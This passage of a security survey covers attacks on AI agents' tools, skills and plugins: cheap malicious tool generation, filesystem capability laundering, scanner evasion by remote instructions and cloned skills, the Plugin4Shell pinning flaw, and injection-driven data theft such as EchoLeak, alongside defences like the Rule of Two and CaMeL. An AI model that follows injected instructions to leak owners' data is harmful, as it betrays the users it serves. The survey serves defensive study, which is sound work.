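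The researchers asked a language model whether the description and code matched, then whether they conflicted, and added a deciding step when the answers disagreed. The 9.93% figure depends on how well this procedure worked. If the figure is roughly right, a mismatch is weak evidence of malice, because outdated documentation and careless writing also cause many mismatches.

In *MalTool*, a February 2026 study, Hu, Jia and colleagues tested how cheaply an attacker could produce tools with harmful code. They defined 13 kinds of harm, including stealing files, deleting records, encrypting data and tying up the processor. For each one, they asked a coding model to write a function that caused it. A program then ran the function in an isolated environment with fake data to confirm that the harm occurred. It also rejected functions whose structure was too similar to earlier ones, so that a scanner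 that recognized one wouldn't automatically recognize the rest. When a function failed, the model tried again.

The researchers collected 100 working tools for each harm, 1,300 in total. With commercial models, the average cost per tool ranged from $0.013 for GPT-4o to $0.033 for Claude Opus 4.6, so all 1,300 would cost between $17 and $43. Safety training made little difference, as models that still had it needed 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for versions without it.

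The models' compliance is striking because the prompts openly described the functions as attacks. But the functions were short and acted on fake files and local test servers, and a model might respond differently to a request aimed at a real victim. The cost covers only writing the code, and the attacker still has to persuade people to install the tool and get agents to choose it.

Hu and colleagues then inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them caused the harm while still doing their advertised jobs. A tool normally can't read the user's conversation unless the agent passes it as an input, but like other code on the user's machine, it can usually read the agent's files.

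The researchers tested six detectors. VirusTotal combines many antivirus engines, Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in ordinary code, and Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup make scanners for agent tools. The table gives the share of the 1,300 separate malicious tools that three of these detectors missed, and the share that all six missed. The last row gives false alarms, calculated from the rates for each category, on 1,147 code repositories of real tools that the researchers treated as harmless.

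| Type of harm | VirusTotal | Tencent A.I.G | Cisco MCP Scanner | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using stolen credentials | 100% | 34% | 1% | 0% |
| Downloading an outside program | 100% | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| Sending local files to an attacker | 100% | 24% | 7% | 4% |
| Searching for saved credentials | 100% | 51% | 97% | 8% |
| Adding false records to a database | 100% | 75% | 100% | 10% |
| Slowing the agent down | 100% | 72% | 100% | 16% |
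| Deleting local files | 100% | 50% | 91% | 39% |
| Encrypting files | 100% | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| Tying up the graphics processor | 100% | 93% | 100% | 85% |
| *Harmless repositories flagged* | 0% | about 38% | about 0.6% | about 66% |

VirusTotal missed all the malicious tools, probably because antivirus engines depend heavily on recognizing known malware and these tools were new. Cisco's scanner was very good at finding tools that contacted an outside address but rarely caught those that did harm only on the machine. An unexpected connection stands out in a small program, whereas many legitimate tools delete files or run long calculations. When the harmful code was inside a real tool, Cisco's scanner missed 20% of the tools that sent local files to an attacker, up from 7%, but only 55% of those that deleted files, down from 91%.

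Running all six detectors together caught most tools for ten of the 13 harms. By Hu and colleagues' own figures, it missed only 10% of the tools for false database records and 16% of those for slowdowns, although they write that it struggles with both. It also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless repositories, which is a larger problem because a registry that blocked everything flagged would lose most of its legitimate tools. Two of the researchers examined 200 flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behavior.

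### Honest tools that an attacker can steer

A tool with an accurate description and harmless code can still give an attacker access to private files. An agent's client starts a local MCP server as a separate program, which normally runs with all the user's file permissions. The user may have to approve a tool call, but approval doesn't limit which files the program can open.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) calls the resulting flaw filesystem capability laundering. For example, an agent might use a tool that reads notes from one folder. If a hostile email causes the agent to request a note at a path that leads to a password file, the tool acts as a confused deputy. It opens the file because the user's account is allowed to, and returns the passwords as if they were a note.

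The researchers define the flaw by comparing two sets. Reach(t) contains every file read or write that tool t can perform when an attacker influences its inputs. B(t; d) contains the reads and writes that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) is not a subset of B(t; d), meaning that it can perform at least one read or write that isn't justified. Because B(t; d) depends on the deployment, the same code can be safe in a general file manager, which may have good reason to open any document, but flawed in a tool for one project.

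Developers rarely write down a tool's boundary, B. The researchers had a language model draft one for each tool from its description, input schema and launch settings, then added any files the source code showed it needed. They did not measure how accurate these boundaries were.

Huang and colleagues began with 21,097 servers listed in nine registries. Many were remote, closed-source or unavailable, and others failed to start, which left 4,806 for classification. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though file handling was not their main purpose. The researchers treat the 787 only as candidates for further checks, not as a count of vulnerable servers. A server that gives an agent memory, for instance, has to save files.

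An automated review of the source code returned results for 4,292 servers and flagged possible file-access flaws in 2,818. The researchers then selected candidates and tested each in three ways:

- They ran the attack without a sandbox and checked whether the tool returned a planted secret from a file outside its boundary.
- They sent an ordinary request inside a sandbox that enforced the boundary, and checked that the tool still worked.
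- They repeated the attack inside the sandbox and checked that the secret did not come back.

The tests confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the exact secret appeared only without the sandbox. The other 14 relied on different evidence, such as a file the tool had written. In 38 cases, the attack got past a file path check the developer had written. The researchers don't say how many candidates they ran, so the share confirmed is unknown. A case counted only if the sandbox stopped the attack, so the 150 can't show how often a sandbox would fail. The tests started with the harmful tool call, and whether an agent would make that call depends on the model.

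Anthropic's server for Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, had two flaws of this kind. One tool added files to a project's next set of changes without checking that they belonged to the project. An agent could use it to add a private key from elsewhere on the disk, then read the key with a second tool that displays pending changes. Both calls would look like routine programming work. The server now rejects files from outside the project.

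The other flaw was in a tool that could turn any folder into a Git project, including one that held login keys. Later calls could then read the keys without leaving the project, so a check on those calls alone would have found nothing wrong. The server no longer includes this tool.

### How much more access servers have than they need

No study has directly measured the gap between the access servers have and the access they need, but Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a starting point in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They searched the code of 2,562 servers from the registry MCP Market for calls to sensitive functions. Network functions appeared in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File functions appeared in 613 (24%), and functions that work directly with the computer's memory in 25 (1%).

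These figures show what the code can do. Many of the calls may be necessary, since a weather server can't work without the network. But the counts allow a rough estimate of unneeded file access. If the servers run locally in the usual way, they all get the user's file permissions, but the search found no file functions in 76% of them. In the filesystem study by Huang and colleagues, 56% of the 4,806 classified servers showed no ability to work with files. Both percentages probably overstate the unneeded access somewhat, because a server has to read its own program files and a search can miss file access inside a library.

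Li and colleagues' 2025 study also concludes that less popular servers contain more risky calls, because servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars account for 1,837 calls. This looks like a mistake. The totals for all levels of popularity add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so 1,837 must be the number of servers with ten or fewer stars. On that reading, the least popular servers use file and system functions less often. File functions appear in 20% of them but in 62% of the 47 servers with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. For system functions, the shares are 45% and 91%. Popular servers may do more, but their popularity doesn't indicate that they need less access.

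Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested two ways of checking servers on nine that a security company had made vulnerable on purpose. Their static analysis, which searches code without running it, flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it doesn't yet support. They flagged all nine by running the servers in isolation, sending them hostile inputs and recording what they did.

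That perfect score calls for some caution. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although each had a different weakness. The tool may have been reacting to something that many JavaScript servers do rather than to the weaknesses, and the comparison included no harmless servers to test this.

Static analysis has other limits. A pattern that matches dangerous code can also match harmless code, and a developer can disguise a call or make it indirectly. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that its software couldn't correctly extract tools that a program adds from a list as it runs. Even a good analysis of published code may not describe the server that people connect to. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), one project searched 39,884 code repositories for flaws but tested no deployed servers. Testing a running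 server avoids some of these problems, but it shows only what the server does under the test conditions.

### Tools added while the agent is running

A review also covers only the tools that exist at the time, and a server can add more later. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the server notifies the client that its list of tools has changed, the client requests the new list, and the model can then choose from it. Developers have ordinary reasons for doing this. A code editor might offer different tools for different file types, or make a tool available only after the user grants a permission.

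Suppose the shop connects its agent to an accounting service to look up invoices. The server offers only a lookup tool, but the shop's credential also allows payments. Months later, the accounting company adds a payment tool. The shop has changed nothing, but its agent can now pay bills, and so can an attacker who compromises the agent through an email. The accounting company had no bad intentions, and the new tool may even have an accurate description and secure code.

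*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains that admitting an MCP server means admitting every tool it offers, now or later, because a typical host gives the model the whole list. According to Errico and colleagues, most hosts enable new tools without telling the user or asking for approval. They note that GitHub's server offers more than 90 tools, so a user could easily overlook a new one even if the host displayed the list. Each new tool also puts new text in front of the model, which gives a malicious server another opportunity for tool poisoning.

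A host or server can require approval when the agent uses a new tool. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a laboratory server that lets new tools be defined during a session and gives them direct access to running instruments. The server applies the same consent rules and code scan to these tools as to the built-in ones. It normally saves them and reloads them after a restart, so a tool made for one experiment remains available in the next.

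*Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes a stricter solution, in which the host keeps a closed list of allowed tools and checks every call against it. The shop's agent could then look up invoices but couldn't use the payment tool until someone at the shop added that tool to the list.

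## What checks before installation catch and miss

A closed list keeps an agent from using unapproved tools, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Few owners read every skill, server and plugin they install, and most rely instead on checks run by a registry or a security product. (A plugin is an add-on for a coding agent that can combine skills, scripts and connections to MCP servers.)

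### Four kinds of check

Pattern scanning searches a package's text and code for signs of known attacks, such as a command that downloads and runs an outside program. It can run as soon as a publisher submits the package. For example, JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a commercial product that scans skills at upload, before they reach developers. Pattern matching can flag harmless code because it doesn't determine what a line is for. Liu and colleagues examined false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner and found that it had flagged a routine Python function as code injection and made-up passwords in test files as real leaks.

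A language model can read the same package and judge whether its contents fit its stated purpose. In March 2026, ClawHub (2026) used GPT-5 mini to review a skill called Mind Security. The model found that the skill mostly did what it claimed but listed some secrets and tools as required when the code treated them as optional or never used them. It rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence. A pattern scanner would probably have missed this mismatch. Such comparisons are promising because 115 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious (73.2%) had undocumented abilities. As with MCP tools, though, a mismatch alone doesn't prove malice.

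The same researchers also used a third approach, which is to run the package in isolation and watch its file access and network traffic. This reveals behavior that the text may hide, but only if it occurs during the test. One malicious skill in their survey, Stealth Ops, downloaded a second program only if it was running outside working hours, had administrator rights, and was on a machine that looked like a company's live server. A short test on an ordinary machine would miss that download.

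Pinning restricts the agent to installing the exact version that a reviewer approved. It usually relies on a hash, a short string computed from the files' contents that changes if even one character in them does. samy-blog.pages.dev describes a small project called Seal that records a hash of every file at review and recomputes the hashes every time the agent is about to load the plugin. If any hash differs, Seal flags or blocks the plugin.

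Pinning doesn't test whether the approved version is safe, and many installations don't use it. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins came with no pinned version or hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in the repository then. Some marketplaces pin their plugins, so the protection depends on where the user gets them.

### How often an alarm is right

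Liu and colleagues report that static scanning alone had a precision of at most 1.1%, while their own behavioral verification method reached 99.6%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. At 1.1%, a reviewer would have to check about 90 flagged skills to find a malicious one.

The two figures come from different tests. For the 1.1%, the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on their whole collection of 98,380 skills and generously assumed that it caught all 157 confirmed malicious ones. They measured the 99.6% on only 300 skills, taking 150 from those 157 and 150 from skills in which their own method had found no suspicious patterns. The sample therefore left out the most difficult cases, the 605 skills that set off a warning when run but that reviewers didn't confirm as malicious.

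A detector's precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, also depends on how common malicious skills are. A detector that catches every malicious skill and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones would produce 0.6 false alarms on average among 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, for a precision of 99.6%. In the full collection, it would flag all 157 malicious skills along with about 390 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 29%. Even the 99.6% may be too high, because the researchers report an average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds, or three in total, which would make the precision about 98%.

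Results from the full collection give a better idea of what each step contributes:

| Step | Skills flagged | Share confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | Roughly 14,000, implied by the reported precision | At most 1.1% |
| The researchers' own scan, using patterns and a language model | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Running those candidates | 762 | 20.6% |
| Review by two people | 157 | 100%, by definition |

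Running the candidate skills raised the share of malicious ones among those still flagged almost sixfold, and human review then raised it nearly fivefold. The pipeline took about 72 hours on one server, so computing power isn't the main obstacle for a registry. But a registry that blocked every skill that triggered a warning when run would block about four unconfirmed skills for each confirmed malicious one, so it needs people to tell them apart.

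Pattern scanners also disagree about what is dangerous. A comparison on ramimac.me covered the five skills that each of eight scanners ranked most suspicious, with any language-model features switched off. Only four skills appeared in more than one scanner's top five. None of the 40 results was malicious. In 31 cases, the scanner had correctly identified a risky-looking but harmless behavior, and the other nine were errors. The scanners did better on a fake cryptocurrency wallet from a known malware campaign, which five of the eight detected.

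### Malicious skills that no check flags

Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, so it doesn't account for malicious skills that a check misses. A scanner that correctly flagged one malicious skill and nothing else would have 100% precision, even if it missed a thousand others. Recall accounts for these misses because it is the share of all malicious skills that a check flags. To calculate it, researchers need to know how many malicious skills there are, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

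In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 94,093 skills matched none of the suspicious patterns. The researchers classed them as likely benign and ran only those they sampled for the 300-skill test. Two reviewers checked that sample and replaced the 12 skills they disagreed about. Even if the final 150 were all harmless, the sample is small enough that up to about 2% of the unflagged skills, or about 1,900, could still be malicious. That would be 12 times the number confirmed, though the true number may be far lower.

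Attackers can also keep revising a package until it passes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. The TrojanPony campaign included 487 repositories on November 26, 2026, and three scanners had passed one of its listed skills. This shows that three clean results can all be wrong, though one skill isn't enough to estimate how often scanners fail. Scanners that inspect only the files in a package will all miss an attack kept somewhere else.

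### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security vendor AIR showed how an attacker could keep the harmful part of a skill outside the package. Its test skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News, the skill contained instructions for the agent to install Stitch's software by following documentation at a web address. AIR owned that address, but at first it led to Google's real documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe.

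AIR then submitted the skill to a repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill looked as popular as the repository. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, designers and salespeople. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but an attacker's script could have used whatever access the agent had.

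Pinning the skill would not have helped, because the installed files never changed. A careful reader would also have had trouble spotting the attack. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and its submission record and found instructions that would be normal in a legitimate skill. Only the address was wrong, and a user would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice. The file was still available in the repository on September 23, three months after AIR published its report.

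AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR used the same report to promote a skill marketplace it was launching. But the weakness doesn't depend on the number. Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after review. A reviewer can reject such skills, or require the publisher to include the pages in the package, where a hash would cover them. Including them would work only if the agent also couldn't fetch newer instructions on its own.

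### Cloned skills

A review also doesn't protect a user who installs an altered copy of the approved skill. Zenity Labs, the research group of another security vendor, reported cloned skills in August 2026. Liu and colleagues had already found one among their 157 malicious skills, a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill with 487 lines instead of 484. The three added lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

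The malicious copy was 98.3% identical to the original, so someone who trusted the original could easily miss the change. A registry could find the change quickly by comparing the two texts, if it knew which was the original. Pinning the copy doesn't help, because the agent will keep installing the same malicious files.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw in plugin pinning, which it named Plugin4Shell. It affected the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a marketplace pins a plugin by recording a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of its code. The agents requested that snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

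Git lets developers create named lines of work called branches. Someone who controls a plugin's repository can give a branch a name that looks exactly like the approved hash. When Claude Code, Codex or Copilot asked for the hash, Git could return different code from that branch instead. The agent would then install that code but report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw in a different step of the download.

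This could happen without any action by users, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When a marketplace approved a new version and changed the pin, the agents fetched the plugin again, which gave an attacker a chance to substitute other code. Even users who had installed only reviewed plugins from a trusted marketplace were exposed.

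To use the flaw, an attacker must first control a plugin's repository. They can publish a harmless plugin and wait for people to adopt it, or take over someone else's. AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that others had hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. Like the 26,000, these are the vendor's own figures. AIR calls the attack "proven end to end", but it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning flaw separately. It built working attacks against all four agents, which is strong evidence that the flaw exists but not that criminals have used it.

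The attack also depends on where the plugin's code is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this restriction in its response, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

To fix this, the agent has to compute which version of the code it downloaded and stop if that differs from the pin. Constantin estimates that this takes one line of code. A marketplace can't solve the problem alone, because the missing check belongs in the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time AIR published, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring it.

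### Tools that run on the publisher's computers

An owner who installs a plugin receives its files and can compute their hash. With a remote MCP server, the publisher keeps the code and can change it at any time without sending the owner anything. The host can pin the tool's name, description and input schema, and refuse to continue if any of them change. But the code could start copying customer records while all three stayed the same.

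Ox Security, another vendor, surveyed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that ran as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Among skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that ran on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. The skill percentages also seem to cover only flagged components.

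The percentages suggest that scanning only code would miss many of the attacks. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most attack techniques in skills were in the written instructions. The percentages don't show how common malicious components are, because they describe only what Ox had already flagged, and the magazine doesn't give the number flagged.

Ox also found that 67% of servers ran on their publishers' own infrastructure, where nobody else could verify the code. It could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. The magazine doesn't specify whether these figures cover all the servers or only flagged ones. In 82% of cases, which must be ones Ox considered malicious, the component was already malicious in the first version Ox observed. Waiting for a suspicious update would not have caught these components, because there was no earlier clean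 version to compare.

### What the checks still achieve

Scanning works best against malware that someone has already identified. Once analysts had found one of the 85 template skills in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a registry could have searched for the shared lines and blocked the rest with very little effort. Even without the shared lines, a scanner could look for skills that both collect credentials and download outside code. That combination appeared in 83 of the 85 skills, but in only five of the other 72 malicious ones.

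Reports also lead to removals, as they did for all 157 confirmed skills. Removal protects people who haven't installed the skills yet, but it doesn't delete copies from users' computers or revoke passwords that an attacker has already stolen. The researchers estimate that malicious skills had gone undetected for three months.

If a registry knows who published a malicious package, it can look for others from the same source and ban the account, as OpenClaw did after Unit 42's reports. Users can also contact a known owner when a package changes unexpectedly. A familiar name is less useful as evidence that a package is safe, because an attacker may have taken over the account or repository.

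A pin that the agent verifies gives the owner a known version to return to. Suppose an attacker takes over the shop's spreadsheet skill a year after the shop installed it. If the shop kept the reviewed files and their hashes, it can block the new version, see which lines changed and restore the old one. Restoring the old files won't make the skill safe if it was malicious from the start or fetches its instructions from a page the attacker controls.

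## How separate permissions combine into a path for data theft

Checks before installation examine one skill, server or plugin at a time. An agent can still leak its owner's data even if every tool passes, because a theft may require several tools that each work as described and are harmless alone.

For example, the shop's support agent reads mail from strangers, looks up customer records and sends replies. It needs all three abilities to be useful, but they are also all a thief needs to steal customer data. The thief can email the agent an instruction to look up records and include them in its reply.

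### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" to name the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication that could carry data out. He warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out its user's data.

Owners can overlook the ability to send data out because so many tools have it. A tool that loads an image from the web sends a request to the image's address, and that address can contain stolen text. Even a link that the agent shows its user can carry data out if the user clicks it. A mail tool often provides all three abilities, since it reads messages from strangers, opens the user's older messages and sends new ones.

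Every route for data theft needs an entry point, a source of private data and a way out, so the number of possible routes is the product of the three counts. Outsiders can reach the shop's agent by email. The agent can take data from the mailbox, the customer database or the cloud account, and it can send data out by email or through a network connection from its code. This gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 possible routes.

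Suppose the shop now connects the agent to a calendar. Outsiders can send invitations to the calendar, it holds private appointments, and the agent can use it to invite anyone. Adding the calendar quadruples the number of routes to 2 × 4 × 3 = 24.

Many of the routes lead to the same customer records, so the possible loss doesn't quadruple. But it becomes harder to secure the agent by closing one channel at a time. If the shop stopped it from sending mail, 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 routes would remain. If the shop removed every way of sending data, or all contact with outside text, no routes would remain.

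### How many combinations MCP servers allow

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted the public MCP servers that offer each ability. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. A language model read the tools' descriptions and three people checked its judgments, which identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then ran these tools in Cursor and confirmed that 1,062 of them (8.7% of all the tools collected) had at least one of the three abilities. Those tools came from 370 servers (27.2% of all the servers).

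Most of these abilities are unsurprising. For instance, 37% of communication and email servers can send data out, and 28% of social media servers take in outside text.

According to Zhao and colleagues, 121 servers take in outside content, 149 read private data and 89 can send data over the network. Only 2 do all three. Choosing one server of each kind gives up to 121 × 149 × 89 = 1,604,581 combinations. This counts possible combinations, not proven attacks.

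The version revised in spring 2026 also gives totals of 128, 155 and 96 servers, so the smaller numbers seem to leave out servers with more than one of the abilities, although the published overlaps don't quite match the difference. Multiplying the larger totals gives 1,904,640 combinations, some of which use the same server more than once.

Nobody connects an agent to all 370 servers, so neither product is a good measure of a particular user's risk. A better measure is the chance that a handful of servers supplies all three abilities. If a user picked servers at random from the 1,360, that chance would be about 4% with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with 20. Real users don't pick at random, and their risk may be higher because some hosts can run commands before the user connects any server.

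The count of 2 servers with all three abilities is probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that the researchers had trouble getting, and several others didn't run properly, so the researchers couldn't confirm what every tool does.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the combinations work. They built ten chains of three tools, planted instructions in outside content such as a web page, and asked Cursor, which they had set to act without approval, to fetch that content. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten tries, but only 36 of the 100 tries succeeded. The most successful chain combined a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail, and it worked eight times. Another chain used a single Microsoft 365 server for all three steps and worked three times.

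The chain that never worked required the agent to read a web page, look up a work plan and publish the plan as the name of a music collection. The researchers conclude that it is harder to get agents to use unrelated tools in sequence. Many of the 1.6 million combinations may therefore be of little use to an attacker.

In a further test with the web fetcher, file reader and Gmail, how often data leaked depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 tries each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The harness sometimes mattered too. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 tries in Codex but only 1 of 15 in Cursor. All of these models date from 2025.

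### EchoLeak, the GitHub leak and later cases

Willison wrote his article after researchers found several such leaks within a few weeks, including one in Microsoft 365 Copilot and one through GitHub's MCP server.

Aim Security, a security company, found the Copilot leak and named it EchoLeak. Copilot answers questions using its user's email and company files. An attacker could send the user an email containing instructions for the model, and the user didn't have to open it. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential files. The instructions led it to put confidential text in an image's address, which the user's browser then requested automatically. Microsoft had restricted which sites images could load from, but the researchers got around this by using a service that was still permitted. Microsoft fixed the flaw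 before Aim Security published it in June 2025, and said it knew of no affected customers.

The GitHub leak, which Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, took the same three steps with different tools. The attacker files an issue (a bug report or request) in a developer's public repository. When the developer asks an agent to look through the issues, instructions in the attacker's issue direct it to read the developer's private repositories. The agent then copies what it finds into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read if the repository is public. Willison points out that a single MCP server supplied all three abilities. The data never had to leave GitHub, so a network filter that allowed GitHub would not have stopped the theft.

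Vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took out of the system. A vendor can do this when it controls the whole product, but it can't do much to protect a user who combines tools from several sources.

In late 2025, PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser, as Willison reports. AIR's test skill followed much the same pattern in June 2026, although users had first installed the skill.

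Willison's collection of posts on the trifecta grew from 21 in January 2026 to 30 in September. This is only weak evidence that attacks continue, because some of the new posts are about products rather than leaks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

If a theft needs three abilities, an owner can prevent it by withholding any one of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

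- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

The rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because "changes state" also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without sending data out.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal an inbox's contents. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. The developer could instead run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. To control C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

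An agent's combination of permissions can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can't send out what it finds. Meta's definition of C also covers changes to those internal systems, so the agent would have to lose the power to make them too.

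The rule is harder to apply to the shop's support agent. Letting it reply only to the person who wrote in would not help, because that person may be the attacker. Limiting the database lookup to that person's own record would work better.

Two properties can be enough for some kinds of harm. An agent with no access to private data can still send spam if it follows instructions in a stranger's text and can post to the web. Meta lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't address, along with the agent's mistakes and false information in its answers. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

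### The objection that useful tasks need all three abilities

An assistant that answers mail can't do its job unless it can read strangers' messages, consult private records and reply. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't easily fit some highly sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

Meta says an agent with all three properties should not work autonomously. Either a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. But many people turn approval off. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent act without asking. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on three of its plans. Meta hopes that other AI agents could eventually do the checking, but an attacker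 could try to mislead those too.

Developers can also limit what agents can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that proposes making agents safer by deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. A shop could probably accept this limit for customer support, where most requests fall into a few types. It suits a general assistant much less well, because people buy one to handle requests nobody planned for.

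The most ambitious defense lets the agent keep all three abilities and controls how data moves between them. The owner then only has to ask whether a particular secret can end up in a particular message, even if the agent can both read secrets and send mail.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the idea it builds on to his own April 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

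Suppose a clerk at the shop asks the agent to find the courier's email address in the latest delivery notice and send the courier today's parcel list. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the notice, extracts an address from it, fetches the parcel list and sends the list to the address. The model writes all this before it or anything else has read the notice.
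2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It stores the notice under a name such as "notice", and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the notice and returns the courier's address. The interpreter accepts only a result in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted notice, it counts as untrusted too.
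5. Before the program sends the mail, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. If parcel lists may go only to known recipients and this address isn't one of them, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the clerk.

Suppose an attacker wrote the notice and included an instruction to send out the customer database. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so the program contains no line that opens the database. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tool to carry it out.

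The attacker could instead replace the courier's address with their own. This would defeat Willison's original design, because it changes the recipient without changing the program. CaMeL can stop the attack at the policy check, because the interpreter records that the recipient's address came from an untrusted source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan "control-flow integrity", meaning that the agent can take only actions laid out in a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's options the agent takes. For example, if the program refunds customers who report a damaged parcel, a false report can trigger a refund.

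The policies protect against theft that leaves the agent's plan unchanged, but someone has to write and maintain them. Strict policies lead to many approval requests, and people who see too many start to approve everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's downsides on current and older models. They adapted AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, so that a coordinating agent passes parts of each task to specialized agents. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each setup. Their extension of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, also protects messages between agents.

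| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
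| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

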